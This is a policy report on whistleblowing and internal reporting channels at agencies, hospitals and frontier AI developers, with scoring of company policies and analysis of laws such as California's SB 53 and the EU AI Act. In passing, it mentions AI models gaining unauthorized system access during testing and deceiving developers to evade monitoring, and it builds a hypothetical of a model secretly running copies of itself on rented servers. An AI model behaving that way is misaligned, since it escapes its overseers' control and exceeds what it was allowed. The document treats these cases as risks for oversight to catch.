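The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets any employee challenge an agency position by filing a "differing professional opinion". The employee first tries to settle the matter informally. If that fails, she submits a written explanation of the agency's position, why she thinks it is wrong and what could happen as a result. A senior official appoints a panel, normally of three people who did not work on the original decision, and the employee can propose one of them. The official decides after receiving the panel's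 report, and the employee can appeal to a more senior official. Under a separate "non-concurrence" procedure, employees can object to a document that is still in draft, and the objection goes with the draft to the person who signs it.

In an agency of roughly 3,000 people, employees usually use the differing opinion procedure only a few times a year. It is hard to say whether that is too few. Most disagreements probably end in conversation, as the rules intend, but some employees may avoid the procedure because it is slow or because they fear for their careers.

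In July 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's chief on-site inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion about new findings on nearby earthquake faults. He argued that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that key equipment could withstand the stronger shaking those faults might produce. A review panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running throughout. Although Peck lost, he got a review by people outside his chain of command and a written answer that the public could read.

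Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, waited much longer, about a decade, for a thorough independent answer to his objections. In the early 1990s he objected to rules that let plants keep operating with certain cracks in the thin tubes that separate radioactive water from the rest of the plant. A tube failed at the Indian Point plant near New York in February 2000, and that year the NRC asked its independent advisory committee to review his opinion. In 2001 the committee concluded that several of his concerns had merit and needed more research, though it did not call for an end to the rules.

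Two prominent cases can't show how often the NRC's dissenters are right or how often they change a decision. Even a success rate would be hard to interpret. If panels sided with employees in half of all cases, the agency might be making many bad decisions, or employees might be filing only when they felt certain to win.

### Guardians and ombuds offices

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried to give staff someone who is as approachable as a colleague but has access to the people in charge. In 2015 a review led by the lawyer Robert Francis recommended that every NHS hospital organization appoint someone staff could take concerns to, and these "Freedom to Speak Up Guardians" became standard over the next few years. A guardian listens to the employee, helps her decide what to raise, takes it to a manager who can act, and later asks what happened. Guardians report regularly to the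 board and can go straight to the chief executive. They usually leave investigations to others.

Guardians handled more than 32,000 cases in the year to March 2024, up from about 20,000 two years earlier. The NHS in England employs roughly 1.5 million people, so this is about two cases per 100 staff, in the same range as the rate for company hotlines in NAVEX's data. Nearly one in five cases involved patient safety. A larger share concerned how colleagues behaved, which is also true of hotline reports.

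It is unclear whether guardians have made staff more willing to speak up. In both the 2021 and 2023 NHS staff surveys, about 62% of respondents felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them. Only about half were confident that their organization would address the concern. Guardians' caseload grew by more than half over roughly the same period, so many people may have gone to a guardian with concerns they would once have taken to someone else. Guardians may also have kept the percentage who felt safe from falling. Every hospital organization had to appoint a guardian, so there is no comparison group without them.

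Aled Jones, Jill Maben and colleagues interviewed 87 guardians for a 2022 study of how hospitals had put the role into practice. They found that the job varied greatly from one hospital to another. Some guardians had too little time for it, and many handled distressing cases alone. A guardian who does the work alongside another job may be easy to talk to but struggle to follow a complicated concern until it is resolved.

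An ombuds officer is a more informal go-between, common at universities, large companies and US government agencies. The profession's standards require the officer to be independent of management, stay impartial, keep conversations confidential and conduct no formal investigations. Visitors can ask whether an odd result is worth raising, practice a difficult conversation or find out which official handles such questions. This suits vague early suspicions, which Martin and colleagues found that formal hospital channels tend to discourage.

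Telling an ombuds officer about a concern normally doesn't count as notifying the organization, so the organization has no duty to respond. The ombuds office is an informal channel, though the organization funds it, and the officer keeps no record that identifies the visitor. The office can warn executives of a pattern without naming anyone, but in a small company the pattern may be a single complaint, which could reveal who made it.

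Research on ombuds offices mostly counts visitors or asks what they and the officers thought of the service. A 2016 review for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on its procedures, relied heavily on such surveys and interviews to study ombuds offices in federal agencies. Visitor satisfaction is a good sign, but it doesn't show how many safety problems reached a decision-maker who would otherwise not have heard of them. A better study would follow each concern to its outcome, which is hard when confidentiality requires the office to keep few records.

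### What carries over to AI developers

The hospital evidence applies fairly well to how employees at AI developers recognize reportable events. "Report any safety concern" is about as vague as the instruction that produced a 14% capture rate in hospitals. A model gaining unauthorized access to an outside system during testing resembles a patient's fall, because it happens at one moment and is easy to name. A dangerous-abilities test that slowly becomes less informative as models change is more like a blood clot, which also develops gradually. A list of reportable events would probably help employees report sudden events, but it could distract them from gradual changes unless it includes some.

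AI developers may find capture rates easier to measure than hospitals do. Computers automatically log much of what happens in a test, so reviewers, who could be an internal audit team, can take a random sample of runs and check whether anyone reported the faults in them. The reviewers should look for faults before seeing employees' reports. The method is much less useful for disagreements, which the logs don't record.

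A version of ASRS run inside one company would protect reporters less than ASRS does. In aviation, the reporter's employer, the regulator and the recipient of the report are separate organizations. A company that collects its own hazard reports can both identify and punish the reporter, which is close to the position the FAA was in when it received no reports. The company could reproduce part of the immunity the FAA offers by promising not to discipline people for honest mistakes they report promptly, but employees would have to trust it to keep that promise.

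Dissent procedures seem better suited to AI developers because they don't depend on having many similar events. A single engineer with one objection can use them and get an independent assessment that a hotline investigator can't provide. Timing is the main difficulty. Peck waited 14 months for a final answer, while a developer may release a model within weeks of testing it. NASA's path and the NRC's non-concurrence procedure fit that schedule better because both attach the objection to a pending decision.

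Independence is also harder to arrange at an AI developer. The NRC's panels judge the safety of other organizations' reactors, and the agency loses no sales if a plant closes. A developer's reviewers would be judging their own employer's product, often while holding its shares. The few people who understand a particular danger may all have worked on the disputed test, which would leave nobody independent inside the company to sit on a panel.

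A company can easily apply one lesson from Columbia by deciding before testing begins who has to prove what. If a release must wait until someone has shown that the test was valid, an engineer who finds a faulty setting only has to show that the result is in doubt. If the release goes ahead unless she can prove the model dangerous, she is in Rocha's position, because her proof may depend on rerunning the test, which nobody has agreed to do.

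## Reporting channels at frontier AI developers

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half withheld their names, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. The signers asked AI companies for four things:

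- no agreements that stop people from criticizing the company over risks, and no loss of equity for doing so
- an anonymous process for raising risks with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- a culture of open criticism, in which employees may discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

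OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, and a safety committee that included board members. It had opened the hotline that April. But a company hotline meets only part of the second request, because the signers also wanted a way to raise concerns with people outside the company.

The next month, news broke that insiders had complained about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, which seemed to require staff to get permission before reporting concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to block such reports. In October, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy.

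In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, began a campaign calling on developers that had not published their whistleblowing policies to do so. One company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. In December, Anthropic published its policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI praised Anthropic for acting without pressure from regulators or a scandal, although a California law protecting whistleblowers at frontier developers took effect on January 1, 2026.

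### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI replaced its three-page reporting policy with a 13-page one on January 12 (OpenAI, 2026). The new policy defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology might harm its customers, other parties or society as a whole. OpenAI gives as examples gaps in the launch process, weak safeguards against a known risk, and new risks from a model's growing abilities. A concern can qualify even if nobody has broken a rule, so the policy covers hazards and many disagreements about risk, which fit poorly into an ordinary hotline form.

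OpenAI handles these concerns quite differently from misconduct:

| Under OpenAI's policy | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Expected first step | Tell whichever listed person or team feels most comfortable | Usually, discuss it in the normal course of work |
| Formal recipients | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or the Integrity Line | Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line |
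| Purpose of the review | Find out whether someone broke a law or policy | Find out whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Target for acknowledgment | 2 business days | None |
| Target for an update | 30 days | None, but Compliance says when its review has ended |

OpenAI's Compliance team records each safety concern and reviews it with subject-matter experts. It may conclude that the appropriate people have already made the decision or are making it. Otherwise, it can take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (which advises OpenAI's leaders on risk), or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that no part of this process is a formal investigation.

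Compliance is therefore checking something close to whether the concern has surfaced. That could help in a case like Columbia, where the managers in charge never heard the engineers' full reasoning. It would help much less when executives have understood an engineer's objection and rejected it. The US nuclear regulator would convene a panel to assess whether she was right, whereas OpenAI's Compliance team could correctly find that well-informed people had made the decision and take no further action.

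OpenAI may handle a breach of its safety rules differently depending on whether it was intentional. The company lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, as an example of an AI safety concern, but it classes an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct. Only a misconduct report comes with an investigator and deadlines, and an engineer who discovers that a colleague skipped a required test will rarely know whether he did it on purpose.

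Employees can use the Integrity Line anonymously and exchange messages with Compliance through it. OpenAI says it can't use the line's metadata to identify them. The company forbids retaliation, including subtle kinds such as deliberately isolating someone, but its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager could try to pass off a punishment as either.

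OpenAI also lets employees report to any outside authority, including several US regulators, Congress and California's attorney general, without telling the company first. It doesn't extend this protection to disclosures to the press, though it notes that EU law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances. OpenAI separately says its confidentiality agreements still forbid revealing trade secrets, subject to the right to make legally protected disclosures. For US employees, the policy therefore does not meet the letter's fourth request.

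AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy with outside experts and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. AIWI still found no appeals process and no way for a dissatisfied employee to go directly to the board's safety committee. It was also unclear how independent Compliance was from the executives. AIWI welcomed the new deadlines, but they appear only in the part of the policy about misconduct.

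### Discussion first

OpenAI's policy asks employees to report possible misconduct without setting further conditions. For AI safety, it asks them to report concerns "that are not being addressed through discussion and collaboration" and need more attention. Employees are expected to discuss a safety concern before reporting it formally, but this is not strictly required, because OpenAI says elsewhere in the policy that they can escalate one "at any time".

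OpenAI has a good reason to prefer informal discussion. It calls evaluating safety concerns "a high context endeavor", and a compliance officer can't tell whether an odd test result matters without asking the people who ran the test, who may be able to fix the problem the same day. The nuclear regulator also expects its staff to try informal discussion before filing a differing opinion.

It is hard to tell when discussion has failed. Suppose an engineer tells her manager that a test is faulty, and he says the team is looking into it. Two weeks later, three days before the release, he says the same thing. Her concern is arguably still "being addressed". OpenAI doesn't say how long she should wait, so an employee who reads the policy cautiously could wait until after the release.

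The wording may also make reporting socially riskier. If the formal channel is for concerns that discussion hasn't resolved, an employee who uses it implies that her colleagues didn't listen, which could earn her the "troublemaker" label that many of Milliken et al.'s interviewees feared. OpenAI also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, it says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is true, but a hesitant employee could take it as advice to drop the matter.

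A preference for discussing safety concerns informally also leaves the company with incomplete records. If employees settle 95 of 100 concerns in conversation, Compliance hears about five at most. It won't know if ten of the other 95 were about the same unreliable test, or if a manager settled some of them by wearing people down.

OpenAI could keep its preference for discussion but reduce these problems by setting a time limit. For example, it could tell employees to escalate any concern that has gone a week without a clear answer or is still open two days before a release. Escalating a concern would then be routine and would no longer imply that a manager had failed.

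### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not made public. Employees can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, a hotline vendor. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer go to the president, Daniela Amodei.

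Anthropic described two other channels on its website in July 2026: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, and a general forum where employees can share concerns and suggest safety improvements. An engineer who noticed a hazard that broke no RSP commitment would probably use the forum. Anthropic's description doesn't mention a duty to answer forum posts. Without such a duty, the forum is an informal route, much like a chat channel. OpenAI's policy gives the same engineer a named recipient and a record.

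Tying the channel to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) means that the officer who receives reports knows the rules and has the authority to apply them. But he is also responsible for carrying out the RSP, so he may be judging his own work. Reports that go to the president instead reach a fellow co-founder, who is unlikely to be as independent as a director elected by the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

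The scope of the channel also changes whenever Anthropic rewrites the RSP. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, and critics said the new version weakened its earlier commitment to pause development if a model became too dangerous. Employees can use the channel to report a broken commitment, but once the company removes a commitment there is no breach to report, even if the danger is the same.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in one respect, by committing to check compliance with its reporting policy through monitoring, internal reviews and external reviews. AIWI called this the first such public commitment by a frontier developer, though it had no details of what Anthropic would measure.

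### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Less is public about the other developers. Much of what is known comes from a survey of companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies.

Google's public code of conduct, which lists reporting channels and bans retaliation, covers Google DeepMind's staff. Google also has internal policies that outsiders can't read. In the 2025 survey, Google DeepMind said that people who report get an acknowledgment within 7 days, an update within 30 days and an outcome within 90 days, and may go to regulators if the company misses these deadlines. It also said the team handling reports includes AI experts. These were the most detailed promises any developer made in the survey.

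In an interview with Fortune (2025), Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. AIWI wrote the following month that Google DeepMind had yet to publish its policy. Both statements can be true, because Google had described its system in a survey without releasing the policy's text. An employee deciding whether to report needs that text, since a survey answer doesn't bind the company.

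Meta's code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the Future of Life Institute couldn't find a public copy, though Meta does have a public link to its reporting line. In a 2025 survey response, xAI said its private policy covered violations of the law. It did not select the options for breaches of a company's own safety framework or for credible safety concerns where no rule was broken. By its own account, xAI therefore had no formal channel designed for most hazards. It accepted anonymous reports but named no technical measures to protect the people who made them, and it set no deadlines.

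Microsoft, which the Institute doesn't grade, said in its February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework that employees could report concerns about the framework through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they wished. This extends a general corporate hotline to AI safety, so the hotline's staff would need to know which engineers to consult.

Even a good reporting channel has to lead to someone with authority over the release. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. They found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75% and Microsoft 25%. These scores rate documents, and a company may have clearly assigned this authority without writing it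 down. But if employees and compliance staff don't know who can stop a release, they could send a correct and urgent report to someone who can only forward it.

### Scores for policies

The Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 in its AI Safety Index, using evidence up to November 2025. It applied 29 criteria in five groups:

| Group, with examples of what earns points | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
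|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access: anonymous two-way reporting, a separate route for reports about executives | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection: a list of banned kinds of retaliation, protection for honest mistakes | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation: an impartial recipient, technical expertise, deadlines, appeals | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running the system: outcome statistics, training, outside certification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
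| AI safety: protection for reporting broken safety commitments or deception of outside evaluators | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The order of the top three means very little. The overall score is the average of the five group averages, and the AI safety group has only four criteria. On the one about reports that a company deceived evaluators or hid risks, OpenAI scored 0, while Google and Anthropic each scored 8. An 8 would have raised OpenAI's average for the group by 8/4 = 2 points and its overall score by 2/5 = 0.4, from 4.8 to 5.2, which would have put it first.

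The three leading companies scored well on letting people report concerns and on promising to protect those who do, but poorly on handling reports once they arrive. They scored zero on checking whether their reporting systems work.

These scores measure what companies write and disclose, so a company can earn full marks for an anonymous channel that nobody has ever used. Some of the evidence came from the companies' own survey answers. Anthropic had not yet published its policy in November 2025, but it scored almost the same as OpenAI, whose policy was public. The Institute seems to have treated some answers cautiously, since Google DeepMind received only 2 out of 10 for giving feedback within three months even though it promised an outcome in 90 days.

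The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' track records separately, using public reports of retaliation and similar disputes. In the December 2025 edition, it found no such reports about the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. This may be because the two companies treat employees well when they raise concerns, or because no employee has dared to talk to a journalist.

The next edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July, with evidence up to June 3. Scores for investigation rose from 2 to 6 at OpenAI, from 3 to 5 at Google and from 1 to 3 at Anthropic. OpenAI received full marks for acknowledging reports within a week and giving feedback within three months. Its policy sets those deadlines only for reports of misconduct, so the score overstates what an engineer with a safety concern would get.

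Anthropic's score for having a separate channel for reports about executives fell from 7 to 0. The main change between the two scores was that Anthropic published its policy, so the Institute could see that reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to another executive. Publishing a policy can therefore lower a company's score, which gives companies that care about their ranking a small reason to keep their policies private.

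Meta's score rose from 2 to 6 for protection and from 0 to 8 for AI safety. Some of the gain may come from giving the Institute more information, since Meta answered its survey in 2026 after being the only US company not to do so in 2025. The Institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but said Meta undermined them by enforcing a nondisparagement agreement against a former employee.

Seven outside experts also graded each company's overall governance, including its corporate structure and its whistleblowing policy and record. They gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. No company earned points for measuring how well its reporting system works, having outsiders certify it, or monitoring for retaliation for a year after a case closes.

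### Whether employees know and trust the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at frontier developers. *AI Companies*, the page for AIWI's publication campaign, reports that a large share of them did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap.

One respondent to an anonymous AIWI survey wrote that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about reporting procedures directly. Another expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former employee told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when someone took the company's training on internal whistleblowing. If that is true, even learning how to report would draw a manager's attention. A company could avoid this by requiring everyone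 to take the training.

These accounts fit the wider research, in which people fear social consequences at least as much as formal punishment. But AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, how it found them or what "a large share" means. It campaigns for better whistleblowing systems, and people who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to it. The comments don't name the companies. They show that some employees distrust the channels, but not how common this is or whether it is worse at one developer than another.

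In 2026, AIWI began a larger survey developed with Coventry University. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI can take part. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI has promised a report, but its survey page gives no results.

The survey's results will be hard to generalize from because employees choose whether to take part. Suppose the six companies have 10,000 eligible employees and 20% of them distrust their reporting channel. If 3% of those who distrust it respond and 1% of the others do, there will be 60 distrustful respondents and 80 others. Distrust among respondents will then be 43%, more than double the true share. The survey could also understate distrust if the most frightened employees avoid it.

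Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it won't compare companies. This protects them, but the survey may not show whether OpenAI's detailed policy has earned more trust than xAI's private one. To exclude impostors, AIWI asks questions that only insiders should be able to answer and checks for suspicious patterns in how people complete the survey. It describes this as monitoring metadata, but elsewhere on the same page it promises not to collect any. Some cautious employees may notice the contradiction and decide not to take the survey.

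A company could get better figures by surveying its entire staff. The Future of Life Institute suggests a target of at least 70% of employees agreeing, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Employees might give their own employer reassuring answers, so an outside group would need to collect the responses and keep them from management. Even then, high agreement would not show that the company acts on the concerns.

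AIWI has also collected summaries of 16 anonymous cases from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI between March 2025 and February 2026. In these cases, concerns about AI safety or company leadership went to regulators or the public. The collection includes only concerns that left the company, so it can't show how many others the internal channels resolved.

### Missing figures on use and outcomes

No frontier developer appears to publish regular figures on how many safety concerns its formal channels receive or what happens to them. AIWI found none, and the Future of Life Institute gave every company zero for measuring outcomes in its July 2026 edition. The closest to an exception is Anthropic, which, according to AIWI, informally shared some information about the use of its channel during a review of the RSP with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models.

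Companies elsewhere do publish such figures. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics about whistleblowing cases, usually in their annual reports. The need to protect the people involved doesn't seem to prevent publication, at least at large companies.

Even a count of reports would be useful. At the median rate in NAVEX's data, a company with OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees would receive about 74 reports a year, and one in the lowest tenth would receive about 14 or fewer. If OpenAI's total were 5, that would suggest employees don't know about the Integrity Line or don't trust it. A total of 80 would be less informative, since most of the reports might be about harassment or expenses.

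To show whether its channels surface safety concerns, OpenAI would have to count AI safety concerns separately and publish how many reached the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, how many of those arrived before the relevant release, and how many led to a change. Compliance already tracks each concern, so OpenAI should be able to produce most of these numbers. In a year with only two or three concerns, it could publish the count without details that might let colleagues recognize who raised them.

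## Laws and outside bodies that back internal reporting

AI developers can change their own reporting policies at any time, but California law has set a minimum for some of them since January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous way to do so.

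### Who and what SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Some duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The number of employees doesn't matter, so the law forbids a 40-person company with a large enough model from punishing its safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger, but doesn't require it to have an anonymous channel until it passes the revenue threshold.

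The law protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A covered employee may report if she has reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

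- the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
- the developer has broken the law's rules on transparency

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Harm to hundreds of people in separate conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify, because it would not come from a single incident.

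The transparency rules require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and also to comply with it, so skipping a test it committed to in the framework now breaches state law. This partly closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues pointed out, in which a developer could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

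The employee may take her report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law therefore protects a conversation with her manager as much as a written complaint. It doesn't protect a disclosure to a journalist, or to a friend on another team who has no authority over the problem.

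If the developer punishes her and she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report.

### The anonymous process

A large developer must offer covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. It must update the reporter every month on the investigation and its response. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those accused of wrongdoing in the report concerned.

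The monthly update could mean that fewer people stay silent because they think reporting is futile, since most people who use company hotlines never learn what happened to their reports. An anonymous reporter sees the update only if she logs back in, which happened with fewer than a third of anonymous reports in NAVEX's data. The quarterly briefing can bring a concern to the board even if every manager who handled it thought it trivial. It is unclear whether a short summary would satisfy the law, and a summary could leave out the detail that made the concern alarming.

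Quarterly briefings are also slow for an AI developer. If an engineer reports a faulty test 21 days before a release, and the next briefing is equally likely to fall on any of the next 91 days, the chance that directors hear of it before the release is 21/91, or about 23%. A company could fix this by briefing directors immediately about any report that concerns a pending release.

SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and doesn't require the investigator to be independent or to understand AI. It lets an employee use the anonymous process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but it bans retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone whose worry was sincere but unreasonable could therefore use the channel properly and still have no protection under SB 53 if her employer worked out who she was.

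SB 53 requires more than some company policies do. OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to regular updates on AI safety concerns, but the law requires them for any report it covers.

Developers must also tell covered employees about these rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel and the notices. From 2027, the attorney general will publish a yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summary won't show how many concerns companies received and settled internally.

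### Two employees with the same evidence

Suppose two employees of an AI developer in San Francisco discover the same problem. One monitors the company's models for signs that they are escaping human control, and the other maintains the billing system. Each notices unexplained charges for rented servers and traces them to a model that has been running copies of itself without permission. Each reasonably believes this could lead to a catastrophe, but their managers tell them to leave it alone.

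The monitoring specialist is a covered employee, so SB 53 protects her if she reports the danger. The billing engineer almost certainly isn't covered, so he has to rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a law or regulation to a government agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the violation.

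He therefore needs a violation to report. If the company promised in its published framework to shut down any model that does this, the managers are breaking SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects him when he reports it. If the framework doesn't mention the situation, he knows of a grave danger but may have no violation to report.

| What the employee reports | Monitoring specialist | Billing engineer |
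|---|---|---|
| A broken promise in the published framework | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 |
| A specific catastrophic danger, with no law broken | SB 53 | Neither |
| A general view that the company takes too many risks | Neither | Neither |

The company doesn't have to open its anonymous process to the billing engineer either, though it would be foolish to turn him away. The boundary between the two jobs may also be unclear. If a manager asks him to look into the charges, he could argue that he has become responsible for addressing the risk, and a court would have to decide.

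Legislators may have wanted to limit the law to people qualified to judge such dangers, but people often come across hazards while doing something else. The billing engineer in this case has the same evidence as the specialist. An employee who has to work out whether his job and his concern meet two legal definitions may also decide it is safer to say nothing.

### Europe, New York and Congress

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires private employers with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel. Those with 50 to 249 workers may share the staff who run it. An impartial person or department must follow up on each report. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that.

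A 30-person laboratory generally has no such duty, but its workers, like those at larger companies, may report straight to the authorities. The Directive also covers contractors, job applicants and former employees. It protects public disclosure only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger.

The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, which at first did not include AI as such. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act, and under the Act's timetable this has applied since August 2, 2026. The Directive can protect employees who raise a safety concern even if they know of no specific broken rule, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a developer that ignores one may be breaking the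 law. The billing engineer would therefore have a stronger case in Dublin than in San Francisco, where the Directive may not help him much because European countries apply it through their own national laws.

European employees can also report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. That chapter asks developers to promote a healthy risk culture and lists possible signs of one. These include anonymous surveys showing that staff know about the reporting channels and are comfortable raising concerns, and yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy.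 Other signs are that staff actively use the channels and that the company acts appropriately on their reports. Signatories don't have to show all of these signs, but the signs concern whether channels work, and the Future of Life Institute gave every developer a zero for measuring whether they do.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it has no whistleblower protections. Employees in New York can instead rely on section 740 of the state's labor law, which protects anyone who tells a supervisor or public body about a practice they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The billing engineer would have a good case under section 740, but he would normally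 have to make a good-faith effort to notify his employer before going to a public body.

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a security vulnerability in an AI system, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Both invented employees could use it, whichever state they worked in. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless lawmakers enact it first.

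| Law | Workers it protects | Danger with no law broken | Internal channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Yes, if catastrophic | Anonymous, at large frontier developers |
| California section 1102.5 | All employees | No | Not required |
| EU Directive, with the AI Act | Workers, contractors, applicants and former employees | Only if ignoring it breaches the Act | Required from 50 workers |
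| New York section 740 | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | Not required |

### How an outside route affects the inside one

The right to report to an outside authority can affect what happens inside a company even if nobody uses it. An executive tempted to set a warning aside has to consider that the person who raised it may take it to the attorney general.

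The possibility of an outside report could also persuade more people to speak up internally. The employee in the earlier example stayed silent because she expected a benefit of 30 points and harm worth 40. Her concern had a 0.6 chance of reaching a decision-maker, who then had a 0.5 chance of acting on it. If the possibility of an outside report raises that second chance to 0.7, her overall chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Her expected benefit is then 42 points, which exceeds the harm, so she tells her manager. These numbers are invented, and the effect depends on executives believing that the authority would understand the report and act on it.

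Companies object that employees will go to the authorities without telling the company first. They made this argument when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) designed its whistleblower program under a 2010 law, which offers informants 10% to 30% of the money collected in large cases. An employee with that incentive might let a problem grow or rush to report it before anyone else. The SEC encouraged internal reporting without requiring it. If someone reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the information as received on the day of the internal report. The employee can therefore give the company time to investigate without losing priority to someone who reports to the SEC in the meantime.

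The evidence suggests that many people report internally first. The SEC has said in several annual reports that around three quarters or more of the insiders who received awards had first raised their concerns within the company. However, award recipients are a small minority of those who contact the SEC. Only half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers had reported internally first. Neither figure shows what would have happened without an outside route, and nobody seems to have tested this for safety concerns at AI developers.

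The details of a law can still give employees a reason to report outside the company. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that the 2010 law's protections against retaliation cover only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only her manager has to rely on other, often weaker, protections, so a careful lawyer might advise her to contact the SEC as well. SB 53 avoids this problem by protecting a report to a manager on the same terms as one to the attorney general.

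Companies also worry, with some reason, that reports will expose secrets. A report about a model's dangerous ability might describe how to make a weapon, and a report about a training run might help a competitor. SB 53 reduces this risk by limiting who may receive a protected report. It also exempts these reports from California's public records law and requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing the reports to other parts of government.

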